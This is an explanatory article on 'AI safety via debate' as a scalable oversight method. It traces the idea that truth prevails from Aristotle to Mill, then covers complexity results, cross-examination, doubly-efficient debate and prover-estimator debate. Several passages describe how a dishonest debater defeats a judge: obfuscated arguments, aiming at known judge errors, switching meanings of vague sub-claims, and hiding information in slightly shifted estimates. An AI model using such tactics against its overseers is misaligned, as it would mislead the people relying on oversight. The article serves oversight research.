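# Whether arguing for the true position gives an advantage in debate

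## What it means for the true side to have an advantage

In a debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Many people have believed that a true position is easier to defend than a false one, and that a listener who hears both sides will usually end up on the correct one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) applied this belief to AI training in *AI safety via debate*. They proposed to train AI systems by having them argue against each other before a human judge who could not check their answers unaided. The proposal rests on what they called their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They did not say they had proved this, and they considered whether it holds in a particular setting to be an empirical question.

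### Older versions of the claim

The claim goes back at least to Aristotle, who wrote in *Rhetoric* that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, so the speakers are at fault when judges decide wrongly. He also wrote that true things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in", which describes the effort of arguing rather than the outcome. But he conceded that some people cannot take instruction, and that even exact knowledge will not easily persuade them. His view that truth tends to prevail therefore assumes a competent speaker and an audience that can be taught.

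In *Areopagitica* (1644), Milton opposed the licensing of books before publication and made truth's advantage depend on the rules of the contest. He asked "who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" He thought truth needed only such an encounter to win, and that licensing was one of the tricks used to defend error.

Mill was more guarded in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that wrong opinions gradually yield to fact and argument, but only if somebody presents the facts and arguments. He trusted people's capacity to correct mistakes but had little faith in their unaided judgment, since he thought ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge any given matter that is not self-evident. He also rejected the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution, calling it one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. He noted that the Reformation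 broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. For Mill, truth's real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it until it reappears in a tolerant age. The 2018 proposal needs assurance about a single contest in front of a single judge, and an advantage that works over centuries does not provide it.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues define the game in five steps.

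1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The running example in "AI safety via debate" is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate ended there. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect any further statement to change the judge's mind.

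The judge should not stop the debate as soon as they feel sure. After Bob's opening, the judge might have been sure of Bali because they had forgotten about passports. After Alice's reply, they might have been sure of Alaska because they did not know about the expedited service. Alice also has to stand by her answer. If she had switched to Hawaii at her second turn, she should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single line through a very large tree of possible points and counterpoints. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree, which no judge could read. One line is still evidence about the rest, provided both debaters are strong and each has steered towards the opponent's weakest point. The debaters also have to be roughly matched, because if Alice is much stronger, she may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot refute.

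In the game as proposed, both debaters can choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Experiments usually assign the sides instead. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, instructs each debater to defend an assigned statement, never concede, and treat winning as the primary objective. Irving and colleagues also assigned the sides in their own test. They explained that people may tell the truth simply because they are inclined to, but if the debater with the true answer beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy even for a debater without that inclination.

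When roles are fixed in this way, the true side is the debater arguing for the correct answer and the false side is the debater arguing for an incorrect one, whatever either believes. An honest debater asserts only what it believes, so it can end up on the false side if its belief is mistaken.

### Equilibrium and dominant strategy

Theoretical work on debate studies what happens when both debaters play as well as possible, which game theory can define in more than one way. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose at random with equal chances, because neither can gain by changing. But random choice is not dominant, because it does worse than paper against someone who always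 plays rock.

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so it is reasonable to speak of "the" result of optimal play. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) build their mathematical model on this fact. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

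A guarantee about dominant strategies, which win whatever the opponent does, is more useful than one about equilibria. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes rules under which one debater defends a claim and the other attacks it. If the claim is correct, the defender can win by arguing honestly and correctly, whatever the attacker tries. If it is incorrect, the attacker can win with overwhelming probability by following the prescribed honest procedure, whatever the defender tries. An earlier set of rules guaranteed only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which each dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but that reply may depend in a complicated way on the strategy it has to beat. A debater under those rules has to work out what its opponent is doing. Li and colleagues also hold that dominant strategies are much easier to reach by training.

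### Four claims that are easy to run together

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie could mean several things, and one can easily be true while another is false. The true side might win when both debaters play optimally. It might need less effort than the false side. It might win more than half of its debates against an equally skilled opponent. Or the judge might be more accurate with the debate than without it.

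The true side can win under optimal play and still have to put in nearly all the effort. The following example adapts a case from Kovařík and Carey. Twenty sealed boxes stand on a table, and a separate coin toss decided whether each is full or empty. The question is whether all twenty are full, and they are. Both debaters know the contents, and each may open a limited number of boxes for the judge, including other boxes on the table that have no bearing on the question. With twenty openings each, the true side wins by opening all twenty relevant boxes, while the false side only has to avoid opening those boxes.

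If each side may open only eighteen boxes, the true side loses even under optimal play. Two relevant boxes stay shut, and the judge puts the chance that both are full at one in four, so "no" looks like the better answer. In this game "no" has the lighter burden of proof, whether or not it is true. If one box had been empty, "no" would have been the true answer, and the side arguing for it could have settled the debate by opening that box. The example depends on a naive judge, who weighs the evidence shown as if no interested party had selected it. A judge who wondered why the false side never opened an empty box would realise that there was none. Kovařík and Carey explicitly assume a naive judge in their model.

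Lying can also take more effort than telling the truth. Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal one pixel. Suppose the true side says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The false side has to invent another explanation, such as a blade of grass behind a dog, and make it fit everything around the spot, since grass would also show green above or below it. In OpenAI's post announcing the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving reported that the honest player tended to win their informal games. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because a detailed lie is hard to construct. These games were not an experiment, but they illustrate the mechanism people seem to have in mind when they say that lying is harder.

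In the one formal experiment of the 2018 paper, the true side usually won, but optimal play did not guarantee it a win. Two debaters saw an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and each declared which digit it would argue for. They then took turns revealing lit pixels, six in all, to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was an image classifier that Irving and colleagues had trained beforehand on randomly chosen pixels. The debaters chose their moves by extensive search with full access to the judge, which approximates optimal play. The true side won on 88.9% of images. Since the same program played both roles, its truth advantage (how much more often an arguer of given skill succeeds with the true answer than with a false one) was 88.9 minus 11.1, or about 78 percentage points. The false side won on the remaining images, roughly one in nine, against near-optimal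 opposition.

The true side may have a winning argument that only a perfect player would find. In that case, a theorem about optimal play is little evidence of how ordinary debaters will do. Irving and colleagues prove such a theorem for the large class of problems called PSPACE, but they acknowledge that no practical system will play optimally, and they call their hope for honest behaviour near the optimum "far from a solid argument".

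Debate also made the judge more accurate in the digit game. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with debate. This comparison somewhat favors debate, because the unaided judge had to choose among ten digits and the debate judge between only two. That advantage was partly offset because the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, accuracy with debate fell to 74.4%. That is still 15 points higher than with random pixels, and is probably the fairer measure of what the debaters' choice of pixels added.

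Whether debate helps a judge depends on how accurate the judge would be without it, not only on how often the true side wins. Suppose a judge gets 90 of 100 two-answer questions right alone but only 70 after hearing debates. The true side has won 70% of the debates, but they have made the judge less accurate. If the questions instead exploit a common misconception, the judge might get 30 right alone and 45 after debate. Debate has then helped, although the true side lost most of the debates. Both comparisons depend on who is judging, as the title finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests.

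Measuring a truth advantage accurately doesn't establish its cause. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the advantage was significant for human persuaders but not for language models. It suggests that the models may have been more persuasive in general, or that people may find deliberate deception difficult. If the second explanation is right, the human persuaders argued less skillfully when assigned the false answer, and part of the measured advantage came from their difficulty with deception rather than from the truth of the claim.

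### True conclusions and true statements

The rules of the digit game allowed the liar to show the judge only real pixels, but it won by choosing ones that made a 4 look like a 9 or a 5 look like an 8. The true side could not always answer, perhaps because it could reveal only lit pixels and so could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

The truth of a conclusion is therefore separate from the truth of the statements offered for it. In the holiday example, suppose that no expedited passport service existed, so Bali was not an option. Bob could still defend this wrong answer using only true statements, such as that Bali is warmer and has nicer beaches. A debater can also support a correct answer with invented evidence.

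Kovařík and Carey allow their debaters to make only true statements, reasoning that debaters gain nothing by lying when the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check and punish it. The outcome can still be as wrong as their scale allows if the answer depends on even one more fact than each debater has turns to reveal. Catching false statements is therefore not enough to protect a judge. Mill had already ranked suppressing facts or arguments among the most serious offences in debate, and added that people continually do it in perfect good faith.

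An AI system that never says anything false could still argue one-sidedly. A rival adviser will correct this only if the better-supported case tends to win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict leaves some of the problem, because the winning debater still chooses which correct claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them.

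## Why the true side wins when debaters have unlimited ability

Irving and colleagues prove that the true side wins in an idealised version of debate, where the debaters have unlimited ability and a computer program with limited time replaces the human judge. The theorem describes which questions the program can settle correctly by judging such a debate. These include many that it could never settle alone.

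### How each statement extends the judge's reach

The judge, H, takes a question q and anything the debaters have written, and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". H must run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for what is practical, because the usual alternative is exponential growth. For a question of length 100, the cube of the length is a million, while 2 to the power of 100 has 31 digits.

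Without debaters, H can answer only the questions it can work out for itself. These make up the class P.

Now let Alice make one statement, x, before H decides. Suppose the question is whether 391 has a divisor between 10 and 20. H would have to search for one, but if Alice writes "17", H only has to do a single division. With very large numbers the search becomes impractical by any known method, and the division stays easy. The answer is "yes" exactly when some statement would pass H's check:

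∃x H(q, x), or "there is an x such that H accepts".

Questions of this form make up the class NP. Alice cannot get a false "yes" past H, because no statement that would pass exists.

Some claims have no short proof that Alice could write down. To show that Alaska is the best holiday destination, she would have to compare it with every other place. Bob can take over that work. If a better destination exists, he names it, and H compares only the two. Alice's claim stands if no reply defeats it:

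∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "there is an x such that for every y, H accepts".

Each further statement adds another quantifier, alternating between "there is" and "for every". With three statements, Alice needs an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer that H accepts. If the number of statements is fixed at n, the questions that debate can settle form the nth level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number can grow polynomially with the length of the question, they form PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions solvable with memory polynomial in the question's length.

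Debates of this kind can settle the same questions as programs with modest memory. A program with modest memory can work out who would win any such debate by trying the possible debates one after another, storing only the line it is currently following. Conversely, two debaters can settle what such a program outputs, even though it can run for an exponentially long time by reusing its memory. Alice states the result after 2 to the power of n steps and what the memory held halfway through. If her result is wrong, at least one half of the run contains a mistake, and Bob picks that half. Alice then states what the memory held at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After n rounds they disagree about one step, which H can check.

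The theorem is therefore that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the correct answer. PSPACE includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, as long as a description of its state stays short.

The mathematics is much older than the AI proposal. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker credits the PSPACE result to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976, and the result for a fixed number of turns essentially to Stockmeyer and Wrathall in the same year. Irving and colleagues later interpreted H as the human supervisor and the debaters as AI systems in training. On this reading, P corresponds to a person who gives the right answers directly, and NP to a person who can only recognise a good answer when an AI system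 produces one. Debate would let the same person supervise answers they could not even recognise as good.

### Why one line of argument can stand for the whole tree

A single line of debate is enough for the judge because perfect debaters never let the outcome change along the way.

All possible debates form a tree, and the end of each debate is marked with the verdict of the judge, H. The earlier positions are then marked by working backwards. If it is Alice's turn, the position is won for Alice when at least one of her possible statements leads to a position won for her. If it is Bob's turn, it is won for Alice only when every one of his possible statements does. Continuing to the top of the tree gives a mark for the opening position, and with a suitable H this mark is the answer to the question. A perfect player in a won position always moves to another won position, and the opponent has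 no move that changes this. The mark at the end of the debate is then the same as the mark at the beginning, so a judge who sees only the end learns the answer.

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes this in terms of strategies. A strategy for Alice is a tree, with one statement at each of her turns and a branch for everything Bob might say. Suppose Alice and Bob take three turns each, with ten possible statements at each turn. There are a million possible debates. Alice's strategy covers 1,000 of them and so does Bob's, but the two strategies share exactly one debate, the one that takes place. The other 999 debates in Alice's strategy contain her answers to objections Bob chose not to raise.

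The judge's confidence therefore has to depend on the debaters' skill as well as on what they say. If Bob is careless, he can lose a winning position at any turn, and the transcript might not show it. Similarly, an amateur can tell who won a game of Go by counting the score. If both players were perfect, the score also shows whether the opening position was a win, but if both were beginners, it is very weak evidence of that.

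### The prime-counting example

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with counting prime numbers. It is easy to check whether one number is prime. But there are 2 to the power of n numbers of up to n binary digits, and the best algorithm they cite for counting the primes among them exactly takes about 2 to the power of n/2 steps. Two debaters can settle the count in front of a judge who only adds, subtracts and checks whether a single number is prime.

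For example, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge will reject her figures at once if they don't add up to seven. The true figures are four and two, so at least one of hers must be wrong. She puts the extra prime in the upper half, Bob contests that half, and she has to split it again.

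| Split | Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice divides her claim | Half that Bob contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 3 | 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 4 | 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 9, 0 for 10 | 9 |

After four splits, Alice is claiming that 9 is prime. The judge divides 9 by 3 and gives Bob the win. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but she would still have ended up defending a false claim about a single number.

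If Alice had started with the true count of six, she could have given the true count for every range. Whichever counts Bob contested, he would always end at a number that Alice had described correctly, so her best opening is the true count. The method also works well for large ranges, because doubling the range adds only one split. Thirty splits are enough for numbers up to about a billion.

Bob has the harder job in this debate because he has to know which half contains the error. In this example, he can count the primes between 9 and 16. With a billion numbers, he would have to know exactly how many primes there are in a range of half a billion, and the theorem assumes that he does.

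### Cross-examination and the amount a judge has to read

In the debate above, Alice revealed her calculation only where Bob asked for it. She could instead write down the whole calculation at the start and let Bob point to one wrong step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call this cross-examination in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

In the prime example, Alice would write sixteen lines, each stating whether that line's number is prime and the total number of primes so far. Her first eight lines are correct and end with a total of four. Line 9 marks 9 as prime and raises the total to five, and the last line gives seven. Bob writes only "9", which takes four bits because there are sixteen lines to choose from. The judge looks only at line 9, and at the total on line 8 if Bob's complaint is about the addition.

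Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to measure how much a judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest total number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must inspect for the true side to be able to force the correct verdict. The length of the transcript does not count.

Their basic bound concerns circuits, which are networks of gates that each take two bits and output one. Any yes-or-no calculation on inputs of a fixed length can be written as a circuit. Suppose Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0.

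1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her record or names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the name of the gate, Alice's value for it, and the values of its two inputs, and checks that single operation.

If the true output is 1 and Alice claims it is 0, at least one gate in her record must be wrong, because a record without mistakes would end in the true output. If she writes 1 for the output gate, she contradicts her own claim, and Bob points to that gate. If her claim is true, she can fill in every gate correctly, and Bob has no mistake to point to. Naming a gate takes log(size) bits, where size is the number of gates and the logarithm is base 2. The gate's two inputs and its output add 3 bits, so the judge reads log(size) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates.

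If Alice doesn't write out the full record, the debaters can trace the circuit backwards, one gate per turn, much as Alice and Bob narrowed down the range of numbers. The judge then has to read the whole path, so the bound on the number of bits read is the depth of the circuit plus one. For a circuit of a million gates arranged 1,000 deep, the bound is 1,001 bits. Cross-examination removes most of this reading but requires Alice to write out a million values.

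The paper's main result is that a debate can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly when the judge reads O(log n) bits, or at most a constant multiple of log n for a question of n bits. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by letting the program receive extra instructions of polynomial length, which are fixed for each question length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that O(log n) bits are enough by applying cross-examination to the judge's work. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out everything the original judge would have calculated when reading it, and Bob points to a mistake. The original judge ran in polynomial time, so its circuit has a polynomial number of gates, and Bob needs only O(log n) bits to point to one. In the other direction, a judge that reads only O(log n) bits can consult only a polynomial number of places in the transcript across all its possible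 runs. The debaters can skip every round that the judge never consults, which leaves a debate of polynomial length, and a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge might do.

A judge cannot manage with much less. Someone who reads 19 bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can consult at most about half a million different places, so if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge needs at least 20. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit. If the circuit has n³ gates, log(size) + 3 comes to about 63. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question takes around 20 bits however complex the problem, but their theorem establishes only how fast the number of bits grows with the length of the question. Nobody has shown that hard problems need much more than the minimum either, and doing so would be a breakthrough.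 A proof that some problem in NP needs log n + 6 bits would imply that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best bound that anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n.

Condon and colleagues had already found that a judge can read even less of the transcript. In their example, a voter hears only a few randomly chosen passages of a debate between two candidates. If the candidates follow a suitable format, the voter can work out the winner with near certainty. Formally, PSPACE is exactly the class of problems that debate can decide when the judge tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits of the debate. This is consistent with the later minimum of log n bits, because Condon and colleagues did not count the bits of the question that the judge reads. When those bits count too, a judge who tosses coins and may be wrong up to a third of the time must read at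 least log n − 3 bits.

### Which judges the theorem covers

The theorem guarantees that a suitable judge exists for each problem, but not that a judge already in place is suitable. For example, a judge that always rules for the debater who claims the larger number runs in polynomial time, but the best strategy under that judge is to exaggerate. The judge in the prime example works because its instructions fit the problem. It requires a figure for each half, checks the sum, and tests the last number.

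A person who could carry out any polynomial-time procedure without mistakes could act as whichever judge a problem required. Irving and colleagues infer that, above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can achieve. They leave open whether people reach that level. Their main worry is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have to rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the more general point that criticism helps only if the judge recognises the flaw it exposes as a flaw.

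A judge may be able to settle a debate about unfamiliar material. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. Bob replies that it follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about one small inference, and the judge may be able to check its logic without knowing what the terms mean. When Alice loses this point, she cannot retreat to another lemma, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

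When a process is random, even a careful check of every step can miss a misleading result. Suppose the question is how many heads to expect in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and Alice describes a run in which every toss comes up heads. No single toss is implausible, so Bob cannot win by pointing to one. He would have to object to the whole run, which has a probability of 1 in 2 to the power of 100. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their halving method works only for processes without chance. They add that fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold, but probably produces a debate that no practical AI system could learn to play.

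"AI Safety via Debate" calls its complexity results "analogies only" and does not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. It takes the results to show that, at least in theory, the quality of human supervision need not be what limits an AI system. The paper also lists what its model leaves out, including mistakes by judges, whose abilities are limited in the model but who never make errors.

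### What one wrong judgment does

In the prime example, the true side can lose if the judge makes a single error. Suppose the judge handles every number up to 16 correctly except 9, which they firmly believe to be prime. Alice claims there are seven primes and makes the same splits as before. Bob contests the false half each time and arrives at 9, where the judge rules for Alice. He could contest other ranges, but Alice's claims about those are true, so he would lose there too. Alice therefore wins with a false answer even though Bob argues perfectly.

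The true answer also loses if the judge wrongly believes that 9 is prime. If Alice says that there are six primes up to 16, Bob contests her count for 9–16, then 9–12, then 9–10, and finally her statement that 9 is not prime. The judge then sides with Bob. In effect, perfect debaters compute the count the judge would reach by testing every number, which here is seven. Debate applies the judge's beliefs, including the mistaken ones, to questions far too large for the judge to work through alone.

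Even if such mistakes are rare, the false side can exploit them. If a judge is wrong about one number in a million, a range of a billion numbers contains about a thousand mistakes, and the false side needs only one. Random mistakes are less dangerous because the false side can't aim for them. If the judge misjudges the last number in 1% of debates, but Alice can't predict which numbers the judge will get wrong, she will win only about 1% of the time. A majority vote of several judges, one of the remedies that Irving and colleagues suggest, would reduce these random mistakes further, but it wouldn't help if most people believed that 9 is prime. The judge was also imperfect in the debates that the false side won in their digit experiment.

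Cross-examination has the same weakness. The judge reads very little, but the verdict depends on one operation that the debaters have selected, and Alice can place her false step wherever the judge is known to make mistakes.

A vague sub-claim can have a similar effect to a wrong judgment. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a sample debate in which the false side claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Two rounds later, the debate has narrowed to the false side's claim that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If this range includes 5, the claim is true, but the false side has already counted 5 in the range below. If it excludes 5, the claim is false, because only 7 is left. A debater who can switch between the two meanings can answer either objection. They propose letting the honest debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, which cannot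 see how the debate has gone since, and then show the judge the answer. They also call this cross-examination, though it differs from the method in which one side writes out a calculation. In theory, it extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a way to tolerate some wrong judgments. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may then change the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every such change.

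In the prime example, suppose Bob can overwrite one answer in sixteen. Alice can no longer win by claiming seven primes, because Bob can correct the judge's belief about 9. But she cannot win with the true count either, because Bob can declare that 13 is not prime. She could still defend "at least five", which remains true whichever answer Bob changes. The rule therefore protects the judge from false claims but also rejects true claims that depend on every detail. *How to Avoid Debate* uses the same kind of robustness to do without an opponent. If a few wrong answers cannot change the result, a single AI system can convince the judge through an interactive proof. This does not work for an exact count of primes, because one wrong answer changes the count.

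The proposal also has to specify which questions the fraction refers to. Human judges might be right about nearly all ordinary questions, but trained debaters could steer towards strange ones that judges usually get wrong. The error rate on ordinary questions would then be a poor guide to the error rate on the questions that decide debates. The institute's post identifies this problem but doesn't resolve it.

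All of these results, including the one on reading time, also assume that Bob can find the flaw in Alice's argument, however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that in earlier forms of debate based on sub-claims, a false side with modest computing power can force the true side to solve an intractable problem to win.

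## Whether the true side still wins when computation is limited

The PSPACE theorem assumes that Bob can find Alice's error however much computation this takes. Real debaters have limited computation, so if a lie takes a minute to construct and a thousand years to refute, the true side will lose, even though it would win with optimal play.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number with large prime factors. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has a practical way of finding the factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and says that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob can run the test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which one, he could factor the number. He faces the same problem each time Alice splits a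 claim further, and if he guesses, he will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim that some range contains no factor. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to make a real debate fail, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so his failure to produce a factor is no evidence for Alice.

They call this an obfuscated argument, meaning a false argument with a flaw somewhere in its many steps that no debater can find with reasonable effort. They met such arguments when they ran debates between people on physics questions, and as far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every question they had been studying. To do so, the debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions,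 the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support a false conclusion easily. The debater doesn't need to know which premises are false. The opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only reply that each step has a small chance of being mistaken. This reverses the asymmetry that Irving and colleagues had hoped for, because refuting the lie takes much more work than telling it.

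### Completeness and soundness

Suppose again that Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. The rules of a debate are complete if Alice can win whenever the claim is true, whatever Bob does. They are sound if Bob can win whenever the claim is false, whatever Alice does. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since the rules would be complete if the judge always ruled for Alice and sound if the judge always ruled for Bob.

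When chance plays a part, both properties become probabilistic. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the judge to accept a true claim with probability at least c and a false claim with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. In the paper's main result, c is 3/5 and s is 2/5, so an honest debater on the true side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s. If each verdict has a 60% chance of being correct, the majority of 101 independent debates is wrong about 2% of the time.

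Their definition also limits the honest debater to a fixed amount of computation, while the opponent may use unlimited computation. They regard this as a formal version of the idea that debates should make it "easier to tell the truth than to lie". The PSPACE theorem is also complete and sound, but it doesn't limit how much computation the honest debater may need.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only the conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. Debaters who run in polynomial time would let the judge decide only problems in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may use randomness and occasionally make mistakes. Complexity theorists believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

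Doubly-efficient debate works under this restriction. Its simplest form applies the cross-examination described earlier to a complete argument that a person with enough time could check step by step, so the judge again checks only one step. Bob can find a mistake by going through the steps in order, which is about as much work as carrying out the procedure himself. Unlimited ability doesn't help Alice, because Bob can see and check every step.

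For a procedure of T steps, each honest debater does work of order T log T, and the judge needs only a constant number of human judgments. The protocol is called doubly efficient because the honest debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does much less work than they do.

Human judgments vary, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extend the method to answers that are partly random. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice searches the literature, discards studies with clear methodological flaws, keeps only randomised trials that measure exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyses what remains, giving her reasons at each step. She leaves out one study and estimates a probability of 3/4 that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine only that study, not the rest of her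 analysis, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The extension requires that small differences in human judgment have little effect on the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this with a number K. If the probability that raters answer "yes" shifts by at most δ on every question, the probability that the final answer is "yes" must shift by less than K times δ. In a procedure of T steps, K can be as large as order T, because the shifts at each step can add up. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the method saves work only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

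The number of judgments can be constant and still be large. When K is 1, the protocol as written has the judge take about 20 million samples of human judgment on the disputed step. The theorem only requires this number to stay the same as the argument gets longer, but a practical version would have to use far fewer samples.

Because the judge works from a sample, it has to tolerate small differences between Alice's estimates and what the raters think. Holland and colleagues show that Alice can exploit this tolerance by shifting each estimate too little to affect the verdict, in a pattern that gives the judge information about a matter the debate was not meant to settle. Each round reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Completeness and soundness do not rule this out, since they concern only the verdict.

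The main limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. In doubly-efficient debate, the system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, where the debaters split a claim into sub-claims and pursue only one of them, it would have to explain only the parts that the reviewer questioned. An argument of polynomial length can still be impractically long. If the number of steps is the cube of the answer's length in words, a 1,000-word answer needs an argument with a billion steps.

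Some conclusions may have no written argument of manageable length. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% confident in a conclusion far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved their results on how little a judge needs to read, they assumed debaters with unlimited computation. They list as an open problem whether the results hold when debaters' computation is limited.

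### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, covers a wider class of problems by using recursion again. Alice no longer has to write everything out, and Bob only has to express reasonable uncertainty about where the flaw might be, rather than find it.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is "yes".
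2. Alice splits the question into a few sub-claims that support her answer.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice chooses a sub-claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and states whether it is too high or too low.
5. The debaters split that sub-claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

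Alice gains points when Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they are wrong in the other direction. In the last round, Bob's probability is wrong if it differs from a human judgment. In earlier rounds, his probability for a claim is wrong if it differs from the one that follows from his probabilities for its sub-claims.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim that depends on ten sub-claims all being true. Nine are true, one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can reply that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Together, these estimates imply that the whole claim is false, which agrees with his original estimate. If Alice picks a sub-claim, it will probably be true, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to one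 point, so she gains very little by obfuscating.

If Alice knows where the flaw is, Bob's 90% is a bad estimate for that sub-claim and she can exploit it. The theorem deals with this by letting Bob consult copies of Alice and use what she knows to improve his estimates. His probabilities can be wrong, as long as Alice can't systematically find errors in them.

Let d be the number of levels in the debate and ρ a limit on how fragile Alice's argument can be, defined precisely in the next part of the theory. If Alice can answer all the sub-claims correctly and her argument stays within that limit, she can guarantee herself an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, however powerful Bob is. If she answers only a fraction f of questions correctly, some Bob can keep her average payoff to at most f/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error η. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly.

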